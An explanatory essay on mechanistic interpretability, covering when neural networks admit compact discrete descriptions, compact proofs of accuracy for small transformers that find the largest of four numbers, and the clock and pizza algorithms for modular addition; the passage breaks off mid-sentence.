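# When Neural Computation Admits a Compact Discrete Description, and When It Does Not

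## What counts as a compact discrete description

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, and no programmer writes the resulting rule. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to recover this rule from the weights. For some small networks, researchers have found a few lines of code or a single formula that can replace the network. For others, including some with only a few hundred weights, nobody has found a description much shorter than the network itself.

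A discrete description describes a network as a program or rule over separate symbols and steps, with no real-valued quantities. "Answer yes if the first two symbols match" is an example. A description is compact if it is much shorter than either the network's weights or a table of its inputs and outputs. It is faithful if it matches the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

### The parts of a network

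A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs (3, 2) and weights (1, −2), the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. A second neuron with the same inputs and weights (2, −1) has the sum 6 − 2 = 4 and outputs 4. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If the rows of the first matrix are these two neurons' weights and the second matrix is the single row (5, 0.5), the layer outputs 5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

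Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which keeps a vector for each position in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. If the vector at some position is (1, 0) and an MLP layer adds (0, 2), the next layer receives (1, 2).

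Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives that position and each earlier one a share, with the shares summing to 1, and uses the shares to mix the values those positions hold. If two positions hold the values 10 and 20 and their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the head outputs 11. The description "copy the first value" is nearly right, but it gives 10.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. If the logits for "4", "5" and "6" are 1.2, 3.0 and 0.4, the network predicts "5". It would still predict "5" if the 3.0 dropped to 1.3, so a description can be somewhat wrong about the numbers inside a network and still match all of its predictions.

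Superposition complicates what counts as a compact discrete description. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and in superposition a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on/off features are stored in a single number h, equal to the first feature minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. Both readings are exact unless the two features are on together, when h is 0 and both look absent. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A purely linear readout does far worse, leaving half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

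With more dimensions, the overlaps become partial. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are on, measuring along the direction of the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. Large models seem to do this too. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the extraction of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with far fewer dimensions than that. This complicates a discrete description because there may be no single number in the layer that corresponds to a symbol, and because interference between features leaves small errors that a rule over clean symbols does not reproduce.

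### When "it implements an algorithm" is a claim

Without further conditions, the claim that a network implements an algorithm is true of every network. A digital computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the network is already a finite discrete object, and "multiply by these matrices in this order" is already an algorithm. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, describes such a program for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. The program simulates the network from a list of its nonzero weights and their addresses. The list's length in bits is roughly the number of nonzero weights times the base-2 logarithm of that number, or about 20 million bits for a million nonzero weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit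 this is not very useful".

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, its behaviour also has a trivial discrete description, a table that lists the output for each input. For a network that takes 10 bits and answers yes or no, this table has 1,024 rows and is perfectly accurate. So almost all the content of the claim that a network has a compact discrete description comes from the word "compact", which means little until one fixes a size, an accuracy and a set of inputs.

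Accuracy matters because a loose standard lets in almost any description. If a network answers yes on 10 of its 1,024 inputs, the description "always no" is 99% accurate but wrong on every input where the answer is yes. The set of inputs matters just as much. A single ReLU neuron copies its input if the inputs are all positive, and outputs zero if they are all negative, but neither description is right for all numbers. Descriptions of larger systems will probably need a stated tolerance for error. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe a range of possibilities, from networks that simply implement a traditional symbolic system to networks so different that symbols have no place in the theory. They expect the truth to lie in between.

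The size of a description is harder to specify than it seems. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates what implementation requires with a hand-built network of 36 weights and four inputs. The corresponding algorithm is a circuit with three gates, which test whether the first two inputs are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two results agree. In the network, one pair of neurons computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so the pair acts as the first gate. On their account, the network implements the circuit if the two match under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. Forcing the pair of neurons into a "same" state must change the network's output exactly as forcing the first gate to "same" would change the circuit's output.

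In trained networks the gates rarely line up with particular neurons, so researchers first re-express a layer's vector in new coordinates, typically by a rotation, and look for the gates there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this re-expression is unrestricted, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. The paper also shows this in practice, on a task of completing sentences in which two people appear and one hands something to the other. The test copied internal values from one run into another and compared the result with the algorithm's prediction. Language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, passed 100% of the time, because a flexible enough re-expression can do the computing itself. A fair measure of a description's size therefore has to include the re-expression as well as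 the program.

### Counting descriptions

Most functions have no compact description, because there are far more functions than short descriptions. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs of 10 bits, and a yes/no function assigns one of two answers to each, so there are 2^1024 such functions. There are only 2^101 − 1 descriptions of up to 100 bits (one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on), and each describes at most one function. The share of functions with a description that short is therefore below 2^−923, or less than one in 10^277.

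The count holds for any description language, because changing the language changes which functions have short descriptions but cannot increase the number of short descriptions available. Fewer than one function in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than its 1,024-bit table. Allowing errors helps little. Fewer than 2^480 functions agree with a given function on at least 90% of inputs, so descriptions of up to 100 bits can approximate at most 2^581 functions this closely, a tiny fraction of the 2^1024 total.

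Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, extends this argument to programs and draws a conclusion about neural networks. Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges are labeled with the names of operations. A program implements the algorithm if replacing each name with a piece of code produces the program. The algorithm is succinct if its size is within a chosen limit that grows more slowly than the program's size. With a square-root limit, for instance, a program of a million symbols would need an algorithm of size at most 1,000. Seiller's proposition is that the share of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. The proof needs a fixed procedure for expanding names into code, because otherwise a graph with one edge, named "run the program", would be a succinct algorithm for any program. Seiller infers that one should not expect succinct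 algorithms for "generic parameter configurations" of large networks.

The proposition is correct, but it leaves the question about trained networks open, because training does not draw programs at random. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured how far from random the results are, using the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) yes/no functions of 7 bits. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. Even in a version tuned to weaken the effect, they estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

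They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. Some 2^64 functions fit those 64 answers perfectly, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks with the stronger bias did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

What counts as simple depends on the measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects that any predictor favours simplicity under some measure of description length. Mingard and colleagues used a standard measure from data compression and report similar results with other measures, which answers much of the objection for functions this small. It is less clear how much of the bias comes from training and how much from the architecture. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient-based training with random sampling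 of weights that fit the training images, and found that the advantage of training generally shrank as the number of images rose from 30 to 600.

A second reason for caution about the proposition is that it counts programs, and a program contains much that a good description leaves out. For example, a network with random weights may well answer "no" to every input. Its function can then be described in one word, even though the list of its weights has no short description.

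Large models may still be complex. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks learn features much as an efficient compressor would select them, moving to a more complex solution once there is enough data to offset its longer description. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, which can justify a very complex solution.

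### Four outcomes

An attempt to describe a network can end in four ways:

- Compact and discrete: the three sameness tests of Geiger and colleagues.
- Compact but continuous: addition on a clock face, by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles.
- Discrete but long: a table of the likeliest next word after each word.
- Neither: the exact logits of a network with random weights.

The sameness tests have little advantage over a full table on four binary inputs, where the table has only 16 rows. If each input can be any of 1,000 shapes, the table has 10^12 rows, but the rule is as short as before.

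The clock example comes from networks that learn addition modulo a fixed number. Levine recounts that these networks use a Fourier "clock", which adds numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The behaviour has a compact discrete description (add, then take the remainder), but that description is not faithful, because the network computes with angles and cosines rather than whole numbers.

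Elhage and colleagues give an example of a long table, a transformer with no layers. It predicts the next token from the present one alone, so at best it approximates how often each token follows another in the training text. Keeping only the top prediction for each token gives a discrete table with one row per token. Entries such as "Obama" after "Barack" cannot be derived from any shorter rule.

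In the last case, the length of the description depends heavily on the accuracy required. A description that reproduces a random network's logits to many decimal places would generally have to be about as long as the weights. If it only has to reproduce the network's yes/no answers on inputs a few bits long, it is quite likely to be very short, based on the findings of Mingard and colleagues.

### Existing, finding and checking

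Whether a short description exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether anyone can tell that it is right are separate questions, though people often quote a result about the first as if it settled the others. Suppose a network's 1,024 answers are the output of a cipher with an 80-bit key. In a language with that cipher built in, a description of little more than 80 bits exists. Finding it may require trying up to 2^80 keys, and without the key the answers look random. Checking a proposed key takes 1,024 comparisons.

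The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For looped transformers with fixed-precision weights, Musat proves that the smallest total weight sufficient to compute a function, measured in units of the precision, approaches K / log₂ K as the complexity K grows. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, this is about 50,000. Many training procedures penalise large weights, so the result is a reason to think that training pushes towards short programs. But the link holds only at the global optimum, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to reach. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary function, so failing to find a short program is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

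The search can sometimes find an algorithm that inspecting the weights does not reveal. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) discusses a network trained on the sameness task, rather than the hand-built one. Its weights do not show whether it implements the three-gate algorithm. Researchers found the gates by running a second optimisation to learn a change of coordinates, and Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough.

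Checking a description is easiest when one can run the network on every input. This brute-force check is trivial for 1,024 inputs but infeasible for 20-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000, of which there are about 10^94. Sampling gives an estimate, while a compact proof can guarantee a bound on the network's accuracy with less computation than the brute-force check. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat accuracy and brevity as separate virtues of an explanation, and regard compact proofs as promising because they account for many such virtues. They also note that two teams have reached incompatible explanations of the same model.

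A description can match a network on every output and still not be faithful to how the network computes them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the fourth level, replacing a layer's activity with a reconstruction leaves the model's behavior unchanged. At the sixth, the description correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to, both inside the network and at its output. A description can meet the fourth level and fail the sixth. For example, "add and take the remainder" would do so for a network that computes with angles.

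## Finding the largest of four numbers, and proving it

"Return the largest number" is about as short as a description of a network can be. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers on this task, worked out how the networks do it, and used the explanation to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The networks are small enough to check by brute force, so one can compare the bound from each shorter proof with the exact accuracy.

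Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs one number. It has one layer with one attention head, no MLP layer, and a residual stream of 32 numbers per position. It has 8,320 weights, and there are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, and took under an hour on one processor. Mean accuracy across the 151 random seeds is 0.9992, so on average a network gets about 13,000 of the possible inputs wrong.

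### A soft maximum

The network gives its answer at the last position, and three paths contribute to the logits there. The attention scores determine how much the head reads from each position. The copying step turns what the head reads into logits. A direct path carries the last token past the head to the output.

There are only 64 tokens, so each path can be written as a table. The table of attention scores has a row for each possible last token and a column for each token the head might read. The scores barely depend on the row and rise steadily with the size of the column's token. In the copying table, the large values lie on the diagonal, so reading a 40 raises the logit for 40. The other entries in a row are on average about 22 lower than the diagonal entry.

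This copying pattern fails for tokens below about 7, where some other entry in the row is larger. This rarely matters, because all four numbers are below 7 in only one sequence in 7,000. The direct path has small entries and mostly adds a slight bias towards larger answers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

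So the head attends more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to, but smaller tokens still get some attention. The softmax function turns scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Raising a token's value by one raises its score by 1.236 on average, so a token gets e^1.236, or about 3.44, times the attention of a token one lower. A single 40 beside three 39s therefore gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or about 53% of the attention, and the 39s share the other 47%. The logit for 40 then exceeds the logit for 39 by roughly (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7 ≈ 1.5, compared with nearly 22 if the head attended only to the 40. If the other three numbers are 36s, the 40 gets about 98% of the attention. These illustrative figures use averages over tokens and networks, so the lead on any actual sequence will differ.

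The behaviour thus has a compact discrete description, "return the largest", while the computation behind it is compact but continuous. It is a weighted average with weights that grow 3.44-fold per step, which explains why 40 wins easily against three 36s but only narrowly against three 39s. The discrete description leaves out this difference, and the narrow wins are also the ones that are hard to prove.

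### What the proof consists of

Each proof has two parts, a general argument and a computation. The general argument shows that a certain procedure, run on the weights of any transformer of this shape, returns a lower bound on that transformer's accuracy. The computation runs the procedure on one particular network. If it returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of all 16.8 million sequences. The general argument is short and the same for every network, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. At one extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation and is vacuous.

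Ayonrinde and Jaburi would grade any explanation of a network's mechanism this way, since a better explanation should give a higher worst-case bound with less computation.

Every explanation of a network leaves something out. Researchers usually test an explanation by replacing the unexplained parts of the network with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and checking that the network still performs about as well. This is evidence about typical behaviour. A proof cannot assume that the unexplained parts behave typically, so it must hold in the worst case, where they take the most damaging values not already ruled out.

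Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 logits ahead. If the proof shows that the rest of the network can shift this lead by at most 3, the answer is certainly right. If the proof can only limit the shift to 6, it must count the sequence as wrong, even if the true shift is 0.1. A low bound on accuracy may therefore mean that the network is inaccurate or that the explanation is incomplete, and here the brute-force check shows which.

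The one remaining gap in all of these proofs is that the general argument applies to exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap, but leave that to future work.

### From 2^47 operations to 2^21

The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the mechanism. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

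The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of its inputs. If any weights are allowed, this fact gives a bound of 0%, because the worst weighted average puts all its weight on a wrong token. Gross and colleagues therefore prove a finer version of it that covers only weights the attention scores could produce.

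In the sequence (12, 30, 50, 20), the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. If the network passes a slightly stricter test on (12, 12, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20), for every order of the first three numbers, it is also right on the original sequence. So the proof only has to test sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It also assumes the worst case for the effect of position, which weakens the result only slightly because the effect is small.

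Most of the reduction in computation comes from counting sequences instead of checking each one. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the network passes the test for 45 of the 50 smaller numbers that could fill the other two places. The 50 can be in any of the first three positions, so the network is right on all 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences that fill the other two places with those 45 numbers. Proving this takes only 50 tests. The whole proof takes about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and gives an average bound of 0.953.

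The computation the proof requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size but only the square of the sequence length. On networks trained to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the same proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations.

A sub-cubic proof cannot loop over every combination of largest, last and third number, so it has to use the network's mechanism to handle them in pairs. Attention to a token hardly depends on the last token and falls quickly as the attended token gets smaller. So for each largest and last number, the proof fixes a gap and considers only sequences in which every number smaller than the largest is at least that far below it. Those smaller numbers get so little attention that the proof can assume the worst about what the head copies from them. If the runner-up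 is closer than the gap, the proof counts the network's answer as wrong. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the gaps are typically between 1 and 5, and this step alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as wrong.

The simplest way of finding the gaps takes longer than the brute-force check. This time does not count towards the length of the proof, which only has to list the gaps and verify them, but it means that a short proof may take a long time to find.

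Working in pairs can also weaken the bound, because each term is minimised separately. Suppose one term in the logits depends on the largest and last numbers, and another on the largest and third. When the largest number is 50, the terms are 10 and −10, and when it is 30, both are 0. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minima add up to −10, because the first assumes the largest number is 30 and the second assumes it is 50. The remedy is to average the first term over the last number and move this average into the second term before minimising. In this example, the minima then add up to 0, which is exact. With this step, the sub-cubic proof takes about 2^21 operations and gives a bound of 0.702, compared with 0.349 without it.

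The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging step | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank attention scores, error bounded by singular values | 2^22 | 0.284 | 2^12 |
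| Low-rank direct path | 2^21 | 0.633 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank direct path, error bounded by singular values | 2^21 | 0.0000034 | 2^13 |
| Attention scores bounded matrix by matrix | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

The bound of 0.0000034 is vacuous in practice because it covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are presumably sequences that repeat one number four times, where how the head divides its attention makes no difference.

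### How much understanding a proof contains

The low-rank proofs use the fact that the table of attention scores is close to rank one. A table has rank one if it is a single column multiplied by a single row, so 64 + 64 numbers would determine all 4,096 entries of this one. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables, and its singular values measure their sizes. Here the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. In the largest rank-one table, the column is almost constant and the row increases with token value. Nearly all of the structure in the scores is therefore that larger tokens get more attention, whatever the last token is.

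Gross and colleagues define an explanation's unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters still needed to specify the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. Splitting the network into paths leaves only the 12,800 entries of the path tables, or 2^14 to the nearest power of two.

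Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross makes the stronger claim that understanding is necessary for a short proof, not just helpful. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. It comes from 102 proof strategies designed by people who already had the explanation, and this evidence cannot rule out a short proof of some other kind. The correlation between proof length and unexplained dimensions also holds partly by construction, since a proof with fewer free numbers has fewer numbers to check.

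The link between faithfulness and tight bounds is easier to test, because the 151 networks differ in how close their attention scores are to rank one. Among proofs of the same length that treat the scores as rank one, the bound is higher for networks whose scores are closer to rank one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the bound as a fraction of the true accuracy rises by about 0.02 for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the first singular value to the second. This ratio averages 620 and accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

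The relation reverses across proofs of different lengths, and proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. The extra understanding shortens the proof, but any inexact simplification loses some accuracy.

### Why small errors become large bounds

The attention scores are the product of four matrices: the embedding of the last token, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the token the head reads. Multiplying these in full takes too much computation for the most efficient proofs, so they separate out the one or two largest rank-one pieces of each matrix, which are quick to handle exactly. This leaves a product of four small remainders that look like noise, which the proof must bound without computing it.

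Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the attention unchanged. In the network examined most closely, the largest such difference in the leftover product is just under 1.85. In the same units, one step in token value is worth about 7 on average. (The network divides scores by √32 before the softmax, and 1.236 × √32 ≈ 7.) The true error is thus about a quarter of a step. Here is what Gross and colleagues could prove about it by various methods, with a rough conversion into steps:

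| Method | Limit on the error | In steps of token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, part of the product multiplied out | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, matrix by matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

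A limit of 390 steps is useless when the tokens themselves span only 63.

The limits that take little computation are so loose because they ignore cancellation. Each entry in a product of two matrices of width 32 is a sum of 32 terms. If every term is +1 or −1 at random, the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 in size, but it could be 32. A limit based only on the sizes of the terms has to allow for 32, which is about 5.7 times the typical size. Multiplying four matrices involves three such rounds of summing, so the overestimate can reach 5.7³, or about 180. Each further matrix can multiply the overestimate by another 5.7, even if the true error stays small.

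Singular values have the same problem. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector, and these maximum stretches multiply only if the vector each matrix stretches most comes out in the direction the next matrix stretches most. For the four remainders, the largest singular values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. The largest singular value of the product of the matrices is only 7.6, because these directions do not line up.

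To use this, a proof has to show that the directions do not line up. A short argument might be enough if the matrices had a known structure. Noise has no such structure, so the proof has to work from the individual entries, which means multiplying the matrices, the computation it was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why errors do not build up from layer to layer.

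With an error limit of 14 steps, the proof can guarantee that the larger of two tokens gets more attention only when they differ by at least 14. In about 40% of sequences, every number is either equal to the largest or at least 14 below it, so this method can't give an accuracy bound much above 0.4. The proof gives 0.316, and other worst-case terms presumably account for the difference. The bound becomes vacuous if the proof uses a rank-one approximation for each of the embedding, query and key matrices and assumes the worst about how the errors combine.

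The remainders do have some structure, though. When Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random ones of the same distribution, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the true value of 1.85. The errors are bigger for larger tokens. They guess that training tolerates this because the runner-up tends to be further below the largest number when that number is high. This structure makes the true error slightly worse and does not help to bound it. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case.

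### The copying step, and later work on attention

Every proof in the table except brute force multiplies out the full copying table. The low-rank proofs therefore save no computation at this size, and their total computation still grows with the square of the vocabulary size times the width. Gross and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap in their understanding. The head copies 64 tokens through 32 dimensions, so the copying table has rank at most 32, while an exact copy would need rank 64. The tokens must therefore share directions, as in superposition, and there is no known short explanation of why the diagonal entry is still the largest in nearly every row despite the overlaps.

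The networks also lack MLP layers and layer normalisation (a rescaling step found in most transformers), and the task is a toy one. Later compact proofs cover networks that compose permutations, and MLP layers in networks that do modular addition. Work from 2026 on attention in larger models has mostly proved narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts such as which tokens receive the most attention. These facts are certified for all small perturbations of a single input, whereas a bound on accuracy has to cover every input.

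In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study real language models, including GPT-2. Researchers often interpret such a model through a stand-in, a network that imitates part of the model but has sparser, more readable features. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far the stand-in can depart from the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, training the stand-in to suit the proof cut this limit by about 90%, which suggests that researchers can make explanations easier to verify as well as search for better proofs. The method does not yet scale to a whole model. It treats each layer separately, starting from a region around activations observed at that layer, so it does not track how errors grow through the earlier layers.

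*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to construct a compact proof for an entire 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. To avoid writing each proof by hand, it uses a crosscoder, a trained network that describes the activity of many layers with one shared list of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error bound from the previous layer by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, then adds the layer's own error. If each of four layers can triple a difference, an initial error of 0.1 becomes 8.1 before any layer adds its own. The resulting bounds are vacuous for the full model, though not within a single MLP layer.

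In each attention score, the paper separates the part due to the average activity at a position from the part due to features of the particular text. In its example, one pair of features interacts far more strongly than any other, so a short list of pairs might be enough to approximate the scores. The paper does not give a complete proof for an attention layer, and the copying step is again among the missing parts.

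## Modular addition and grokking

In addition modulo 59, 20 + 45 is 6, the remainder after dividing 65 by 59. The rule fits on one line, and there are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so a brute-force check is trivial. Networks that learn modular addition are a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability. Unlike the networks that find the largest of four numbers, they have an MLP layer, which performs much of the computation.

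Networks trained on modular addition also show grokking, a late jump from memorising the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small transformers that had to fill in the missing entries of a table, such as x ÷ y modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no information about digits or order. With half of the division table as training data, one network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other entries barely improved before step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right.

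A short rule does not guarantee grokking. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 memorised their training examples but did not generalise within the time allowed, even when those examples covered 95% of the table. For modular addition, however, a plot of one network's output weights showed the numbers arranged in a ring, with each step around it adding 8.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such rings are for. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network places numbers on circles and adds them as angles. Each circle has a frequency k, and the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. Counting from 0 up to p therefore takes the point around the circle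 k times. For each frequency, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The cosine, for instance, equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The final matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

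The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with modulus 59 and frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. On its frequency-12 circle, 20 is at 24.4° and 45 is at 54.9°. The angles add up to 79.3°, which is the position of 6, the correct answer. But 11 is only 6.1° further on, because adding 5 to a number moves it 60/59 of a full turn. Frequency 12 alone gives 11 a score of 0.994, against 1 for 6. The other frequencies separate the two answers, as the table shows with all four weighted equally.

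| Answer | k = 12 | k = 18 | k = 21 | k = 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 0.994 | −0.987 | 0.185 | 0.659 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.659 | 0.289 | 0.080 | 0.862 | 1.89 |
| 7 | 0.289 | −0.339 | −0.618 | −0.698 | −1.37 |

The closest wrong answers are 25 and 46, which tie at 1.89, so the right answer leads by 2.11.

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The evidence for the formula is strongest near the output. The matrix that converts neuron activity into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. The sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷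 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the network's departures from the formula seem to be noise that slightly hurts its performance. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else improved it.

The evidence is weaker inside the MLP layer. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance; the other 79 fit less well. Nanda and colleagues showed that the layer's outputs match step 2, but they did not explain how the ReLU neurons produce them.

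### Clock and pizza

Step 2 requires multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), which is awkward for a layer of ReLU neurons. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute the multiplication to attention, since an attention head multiplies values by attention weights that also depend on the input. They call this algorithm the clock, and ask what happens if the attention weights are constant, so that the heads can only average the values.

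Zhong and colleagues found that such a network uses the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. In the example, the midpoint of the points at 24.4° and 54.9° lies in the direction 39.7°, and doubling this angle gives 79.3°, the position of 6. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The possible answers therefore divide the disc into slices, so they called the algorithm the pizza. Doubling an angle needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

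The two algorithms produce different logits. For one frequency, they are:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 20 and 45, it is 0.965, 0.389, 0.949 and 0.530 at the four frequencies, so the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a total of 2.83 instead of 4. The algorithm is weak at a frequency where the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre. For 0 and 27, for example, the factor at frequency 12 is only 0.03, and the network must rely on the other frequencies.

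Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a network with constant attention, keeping only one circle in its embeddings. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. As they moved gradually from constant to ordinary attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, with wider networks switching closer to ordinary attention.

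Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. These figures may overstate the variety, because the test for circularity required each of the first four principal components of the embeddings (the directions in which they vary most) to be almost purely one wave. Some of the curves looked like Lissajous figures, the shapes made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so these networks may combine the same kinds of waves as the circular ones.

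### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 must be 10 modulo 91.

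Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller moduli to split into. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. In the example, the nearest neighbours of 6 are:

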